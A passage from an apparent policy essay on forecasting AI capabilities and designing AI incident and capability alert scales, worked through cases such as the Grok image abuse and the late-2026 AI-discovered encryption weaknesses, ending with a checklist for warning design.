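| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |

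Most of the errors were underestimates of how fast AI would advance. The respondents in 2025 came mainly through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Even this group underestimated AI's hacking ability. Biosecurity experts made larger errors. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that most of those it consulted had not expected AI to cross one critical threshold before 2030, but AI had already crossed it in early 2025.

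Forecasters in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in cheap hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so multiplying every forecast by a fixed amount would be a mistake. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, which may partly explain why the 2025 forecasts did well on benchmarks with a visible trend. Epoch AI thinks many people forecast Cybench results poorly because they relied on how hard the test looked and ignored its trend.

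OpenAI raised its biology rating as a precaution, so forecasting that rating partly meant predicting how cautious the company would be. Epoch AI argues that forecasters mainly underestimated how much models could help non-experts.

Smith found success rates hard to interpret for intelligence estimates, and they are as hard to interpret for AI forecasts. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) grades its own past predictions as 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses. It argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of the predictions concerned unusual events. Without a probability for each prediction, nobody can tell whether 31 hits out of 59 is a good result.

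The main danger with thresholds set in advance is that a model will cross them before the safeguards are ready. The Cybench score was 35 per cent when people made their forecasts. The median forecast implied a gain of 27 points in a year, but the actual gain was 47. If scores rose steadily, models reached the forecast level in about seven months, so a developer that had timed its safeguards for the end of the year would have been about five months late.

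A developer should therefore tie the threshold to a test result, never to a date. Preparation should start well before the median forecast, for example when forecasters give a 10 per cent chance of crossing the threshold within the time the safeguards take to build. That margin is small, since superforecasters gave the Olympiad gold only a 2.3 per cent chance and it still happened. Testing at fixed intervals protects against forecasting errors too large for the margin to cover.

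A good record on short-term questions does not show that someone's forecasts of catastrophes are accurate. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to how high they rated the long-term risks to humanity.

### What to score when disasters are rare

A centre can break a rare danger into steps and score its forecasts of the early ones, which happen often. Suppose a developer puts the chance that an attacker gets past its filters at 10 per cent, the chance that the attacker then makes a working weapon at 2 per cent, and the chance that the weapon causes mass deaths at 5 per cent. The product is 0.01 per cent. If hired testers then get past the filters half the time, the first figure should be nearer 50 per cent, which raises the total to 0.05 per cent. The other two figures remain guesses, but the test has corrected a fivefold error in the estimate. Forecasts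 of whether outside testers will break a safeguard within six months, or reproduce a dangerous result, can give the centre dozens of outcomes a year to check.

Near misses add more cases, provided the centre decides beforehand how much each one counts. Suppose 10 "likely" warnings led to 4 harms and 3 near misses. Counting only harms gives a rate of 40 per cent, below the band of 55 to 80. Counting each near miss as half a harm gives 55 per cent, just inside the band. Mandel and Barnes gave unclear outcomes partial scores of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and published the overall score with and without them. A warning centre should also publish both scores, because otherwise the team being scored can choose the more flattering one.

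Two teams can also rate the same cases without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they agree on 35 of 50 cases, or 70 per cent, and each team rates 60 per cent of cases low, 30 per cent medium and 10 per cent high. If they rated at random in those proportions, they would agree 46 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). Their agreement is therefore 24 percentage points above chance out of a possible 54, or 44 per cent, which suggests that the definitions leave a lot to personal judgement. The disputed cases show which definitions to rewrite. If the original rating has no percentage, the second team can supply one by reading the report, a method that *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) describes for intelligence assessments. Agreement does not prove accuracy. All nineteen groups of officials in Friedman's study were overconfident.

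Finally, the centre can replay past incidents, as Gomez and colleagues did with ten. Assessors who know how a case ended will find the warning signs obvious. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns of a similar problem in tests of AI forecasters, where information about the answers leaks into trials on questions already resolved. Someone outside the rating team should therefore remove names and any reports written after a fixed date from each file, then give it to people who did not follow the case. A language model is a poor assessor of any incident that its training data may cover.

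The files must include cases in which nothing happened, or the replay cannot reveal false alarms. With 10 harmful cases and 40 harmless ones, the centre can fill in a table of hits, misses and false alarms for each threshold, as for the river gauge, and see how many more misses or false alarms would result from moving the threshold. It should also record how long before the harm the level would have gone up, because an alert a day before an attack comes too late for a hospital that needs a month to stock a vaccine.

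## Two alert scales for AI, worked through

The two scales below are illustrations that combine the choices from the earlier sections. One rates the harm an incident has done, and the other rates what AI has newly made possible. Both could be tested, but nobody has done so yet. Their figures are invented, and a government that wanted to use the scales would have to set its own.

### The incident scale

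Each notice carries the title "AI incident severity: harm confirmed to", followed by a date.

| Level | People killed or seriously injured | Other people harmed | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4, limited | None | Up to 999 | Under $10 million |
| 2 of 4, serious | 1 to 9 | 1,000 to 9,999 | From $10 million |
| 3 of 4, major | 10 to 99 | 10,000 to 99,999 | From $100 million |
| 4 of 4, extreme | 100 or more | 100,000 or more | From $1 billion |

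An incident gets the highest level it reaches in any column. "Other people harmed" means people who needed medical or psychological care, lost money they could not recover, or had private records or intimate images exposed. Harm from the same root cause within 90 days counts as one incident.

Every column rises tenfold at each level, so the exchange rate between harms is the same throughout the scale. A death or serious injury counts as much as 1,000 people harmed less badly, or $10 million lost. Many people will dislike that rate, but any scale that covers several kinds of harm contains one, and a published table lets them argue about it.

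| Level | Who acts | What they do | Who issues it | Alert expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider | Fixes the fault and lists it in a quarterly summary | The provider | No alert |
| 2 | Other providers with similar systems | Check for the same fault within 14 days | The regulator | 30 days |
| 3 | The provider | Switches off the function at fault within 6 hours | The regulator | 15 days |
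| 4 | Ministers and other affected countries | Start a joint response and give the public one instruction | The regulator, which then informs ministers | 7 days |

Each level requires its own action as well as those of the levels below it. The rating stays on record permanently because harm already done does not go away, but the duty to act expires. To renew an alert, the regulator must cite evidence newer than the last notice.

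The regulator gives a near miss a separate mark, made up of the letter N and the level the event could have reached. It adds the mark when one more failure would have brought the harm to Level 2 or above. If a company leaves a database of 50,000 patients' records open and nobody copies it, the notice reads "no harm, N3". Similar providers then check their own systems, as they would at Level 2. The rule allows for only one more failure because any event could become a catastrophe if enough further failures are imagined. The mark never raises the level, so "Level 3" always means that people have been harmed.

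### A sudden harm and a slow one

The fake sexualised images that Grok's users made are a fair test of how the scale handles a sudden incident. At the peak rate of about 6,700 images an hour, and if each image showed a different person, the incident would have reached Level 2 in nine minutes, Level 3 in an hour and a half and Level 4 in fifteen hours. The provider would have had to switch off the image tool on the first day, which is what a regulator would want.

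The case also shows two problems with the scale. The table counts people, but the early figures counted images. If each victim appeared in ten images on average, the case would have taken six days to reach Level 4. At that level, the images would rank with an accident that killed 100 people, which some readers would find offensive. Printing the column that set the level, as in "Level 4 (people harmed)", reduces the offence, but the scale still puts the two harms at the same level.

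Some harms don't fit any column. Stolen secrets have no casualty count and often no price, so the campaign in which hackers used Claude Code to spy would probably rate Level 1, with a near-miss mark because the same access could arguably have been used for sabotage.

Slow harm strains the scale much more. OpenAI's October 2025 figures imply that a little over half a million of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them would have been unwell without a chatbot. The level depends on the share of cases that the chatbot caused or made worse:

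| Share of the 500,000 | People harmed | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.2% | Under 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.2% | 1,000 | 2 |
| 2% | 10,000 | 3 |
| 20% | 100,000 | 4 |

Nobody knows the share, so an honest notice would read "Level not yet known, between 1 and 4". A regulator can still use that notice to order a study that would narrow the range. For example, a developer changing how its model answers distressed users could introduce the change in some regions a month before others and compare the regions.

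The expiry rule fails here too, because the harm has no end date. The regulator should move such a case to a standing list and review it every three months. It would issue a new alert only if the rate rose by 25% or passed a fixed ceiling.

### The capability scale

Each notice is titled "AI capability change: who could newly do serious harm". The level names the least capable attacker who could now do something with AI's help that they could not do when the last alert on that danger went out. The people such an attacker would target need to prepare.

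| Level | Threshold | Who acts | What they do | Alert expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3, states | A well-funded government team could newly do serious harm | Organisations that foreign states target, and their suppliers | Start the listed defence within 30 days and name a finishing date | 90 days |
| 2 of 3, professionals | A skilled criminal group could | Banks, hospitals, utilities and software makers as well | Install the listed protection within 14 days; developers limit the ability to vetted users | 30 days |
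| 3 of 3, novices | A person without specialist training could | Emergency services and the public as well | Developers withhold the ability; the public follows one named instruction | 14 days |

One national coordinator issues alerts at all three levels, after a technical team outside the developer has checked the evidence. Developers must report a new ability to the coordinator within 72 hours, but they cannot set the level. If no attacker could use the ability yet, the coordinator lists it in a public register without issuing an alert. Every ability stays in the register after its alert expires.

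Each alert must also state what is newly possible and for whom, how likely misuse is within a specified period, and how good the evidence is. The word "demonstrated" or "precautionary" follows the level.

The level does not reflect likelihood, so a Level 1 alert can carry a higher chance of misuse than a Level 3. For example, a foreign intelligence service may be far more likely than a novice to use a new ability. Readers can use the level to see whether an alert concerns them, but they need the percentage to know how worried to be.

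### The encryption warnings of late 2026

A recent series of warnings about encryption is a hard test of this scale. The encryption methods RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography protect most web traffic and card payments. A large quantum computer could break both, so governments have been replacing them with "post-quantum" methods. In June 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to move their most valuable systems to these methods by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). Two of the main replacements rely on the mathematics of lattices, which are grids in many dimensions.

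On 30 November, after days of online speculation about a "bombshell" in encryption, Anthropic published a new attack on lattice problems (Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026)). Two weeks earlier, it had shared the work with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack needs a quantum computer. Against current standards, it also needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. The panel advised everyone to continue with the replacement. Anthropic saw no practical danger either, but said its long-term confidence in this kind of lattice had fallen.

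On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government networks and breaks foreign codes, urged the operators and suppliers of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA's guidance listed cryptographic methods to find and remove, including some used for websites and cryptocurrencies, without stating that anyone had broken them. The same day the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies said recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. Eight technology companies urged organisations to move "as soon as possible". Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, posted, "Do not ignore this. Do not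 underestimate it."

Bitcoin fell on 3 December from more than $59,000 to about $51,000, a two-year low, and recovered to above $54,000 by late morning (CBS News' *Bitcoin is tanking amid rising quantum computing risks. Here's why*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that day that the discovery was valid, that it concerned other algorithms and that it was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's lattice work (Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, 2026). That evening the US standards agency, NIST (2026), said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the move to them.

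On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said jointly that each had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and "aren't an immediate threat to the public". Both companies brought their own move forward to the first half of 2027.

### Two questions, one word

| Phrase | Who used it | Question it answered |
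|---|---|---|
| "Immediately accelerate" | NSA, 2 December | How soon should operators of sensitive networks act? |
| "Do not present an immediate and widespread threat" | Three US agencies, 2 December | How soon will harm come, and to how many? |
| "As soon as possible" | Eight companies, 2 December | How soon should every organisation act? |
| "Remains confident" | NIST, 3 December | Are the replacement methods sound? |
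| "Aren't an immediate threat to the public" | Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | How soon will harm reach ordinary people? |

On 2 December "immediate" described both the action that officials wanted and the harm that they did not expect. The two statements are compatible, because an attacker can copy encrypted data now and read it years later. Suppose the data must stay secret for *S* years, replacing the encryption takes *M* years, and attackers will be able to break the old method in *T* years. The last data encrypted the old way stays safe only if

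*M* + *S* ≤ *T*

so an organisation has at most *T* − *M* − *S* years before it must start. Take *T* as 12. A ministry whose files must stay secret for 15 years and whose replacement takes 4 is already 7 years late. A shop whose card data loses its value in 3 years, and which can switch in 1, has 8 years to spare. No harm is immediate in either case, yet the ministry should start today.

The reassurance was also ambiguous, because a threat that is not "immediate and widespread" could still be immediate for a few targets. The British prime minister's office avoided this ambiguity by calling the danger neither imminent nor pervasive (The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026)).

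The timing confused readers in another way. On Monday they learned that the mathematics behind the replacement was slightly less certain than experts had thought, and on Wednesday that they should hurry to adopt the replacement. The NSA did not explain that its warning concerned something else, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the warning as following Anthropic's disclosures. The companies that had made the discovery took three days to publicly distinguish the warning from the discovery.

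The evidence that people misread the warnings comes from journalists and experts, not surveys. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reported that experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. According to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, the announcements raised concern that the threat had already arrived.

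Bitcoin's fall is weaker evidence of misreading than it looks. Owners use elliptic-curve signatures to prove that they control their coins, and Prince had advised people to assume that elliptic curves were affected. An investor who understood that harm was years away could still have sold, because a coin that a thief may be able to steal in ten years is worth less now.

Misreading a warning like this can lead people to rush. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, expects a rushed replacement to be far more expensive than a planned one and to risk taking important systems offline. British officials handled this best. On 2 December the head of the National Cyber Security Centre asked organisations with sensitive data or complex systems to speed up and recommended a "measured approach" for most users, so each reader could tell which advice applied to them.

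### The alert rewritten

The lattice papers would have gone into the register without an alert, because no attacker could use them. The entry might read: "There is a new quantum attack on lattice problems, but nobody can use it against current standards. Continue replacing older encryption, and choose the highest security level your system supports."

The weaknesses in current encryption call for a Level 1 alert. The facts in this example come from what agencies and companies published between 2 and 5 December. The percentages, the panel, and the dates for action and review are invented.

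| Line | Text |
|---|---|
| Level | AI capability change, Level 1 of 3 (states), precautionary. Issued 2 December 2026. |
| What is newly possible | AI companies have found mathematical weaknesses in some encryption now in use. We are not naming the methods, because that would help attackers. |
| What this is not about | Anthropic's lattice research of 30 November. The new post-quantum standards do not have these weaknesses. |
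| For whom | Well-funded government teams, if they make the same discovery. We do not expect criminals to manage it. |
| How soon harm could come | 1 to 5 per cent chance that an attacker reads protected government data this way by December 2027, and 30 to 70 per cent by December 2036, if operators change nothing. |
| Confidence | We have high confidence that the weaknesses exist, because two companies found weaknesses separately. We have low confidence in the percentages, because few people have studied the question. |
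| Who should act now | Operators and suppliers of classified and military networks, and anyone whose data must stay secret for ten years or more. List every use of the methods in our guidance by 1 January and name a date for replacing them. Attackers can store your data today and read it later. |
| Everyone else | Keep to your present replacement plan and install software updates as usual. |
| Review | An independent panel will decide in December 2027 whether the harm occurred. Next update on 16 December, even if nothing has changed. Expires on 2 March 2027. |

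Separate lines for action and harm remove the apparent contradiction, and the third line removes the confusion with the lattice papers. The specimen is still long, so a news story would probably keep only the level and one percentage, and "70 per cent" would make the stronger headline. It also gives bitcoin owners no separate advice, because a line for them would have been a clue to which method was weak. The alert would probably not have prevented the fall in price. Anyone planning to use it should first test it on readers.

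### Warning about a secret

The senders had good reasons to be vague. Telling a rival which method is weak saves it most of the search. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld even the exact dates of their discoveries, and consulted the government on what to disclose and when.

But instructions can reveal information that was deliberately left out of the explanation. The NSA's guidance had to list the methods that operators should remove. According to Soghoian, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from that list that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. The NSA could have sent the list privately, but contractors and vendors needed it too, so it would probably have leaked. The agency could also have disguised the list by adding unaffected methods, but operators would then have wasted work removing them.

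The senders' lack of time is a weaker defence. Rumours were already spreading, and *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that Anthropic had paused its AI cryptography research in October and Google in November, both at the NSA's request. The agency had therefore been worried for weeks. That may still be a short time for three agencies, several companies and an ally to agree on a text, especially when few people are allowed to read it. But the sentence "this is not about the lattice papers" revealed nothing secret and could have gone out on the first day.

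When the evidence is secret, a coordinator can still publish who should act and by when, who doesn't need to act, what the alert does not cover and when the next notice will come. The coordinator can also give an outside panel a sealed file listing the affected methods, the percentages and the reasons for them, and announce when the panel will open it. The panel can then score the warning, and the coordinator cannot quietly change its account.

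Readers can't check an alert level for themselves, whatever the scale, so much depends on who issues it. Soghoian notes that many cryptographers distrust the NSA, which breaks codes as well as protecting them and may have known about the weaknesses before the companies did. He proposes that NIST speak for the government and that independent cryptographers be briefed and allowed to talk. Britain's confirmation helped because it came from a second agency, though that agency had learned of the discovery from the Americans. Faisal reports that the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive AI code-breaking work and give the agency the first look at significant findings. If the rules took effect, fewer independent experts would be able to check the next warning.

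### Checklist

1. Name the readers and the decision they have to make.
2. Choose the one quantity that decision depends on and put it in the title. Keep harm done and new abilities on separate scales.
3. For each level, write down who does what, by when and who pays. Delete any level without an action of its own.
4. Set each threshold where the action becomes worth its cost. If nobody can estimate the probability, use a test result.
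5. Choose an issuer who neither gains nor loses from the level, and fix the tests and the rule for combining them before any results arrive.
6. Set a lower threshold for coming down than for going up, an expiry date and the evidence needed for renewal.
7. Give the likelihood as a range of percentages, with the event and the period. Put the number before the word.
8. State confidence in a sentence of its own.
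9. Use separate lines for how soon to act and how soon harm could come.
10. Mention any other warning in the news that readers could confuse with this one.
11. Test the draft on people who will receive it, and on the chatbots that will summarise it for them.
12. Cap the alerts that interrupt each reader, counting every sender.
13. Record a percentage on the day of issue, and name an outsider who will decide whether the event happened.
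14. If the evidence is secret, lodge a sealed copy and announce when it will be opened.
15. Publish an account within 30 days of the end of any alert that proved wholly or partly wrong.
16. Every year, score all the levels, including the lowest, and test the wording again on new readers.
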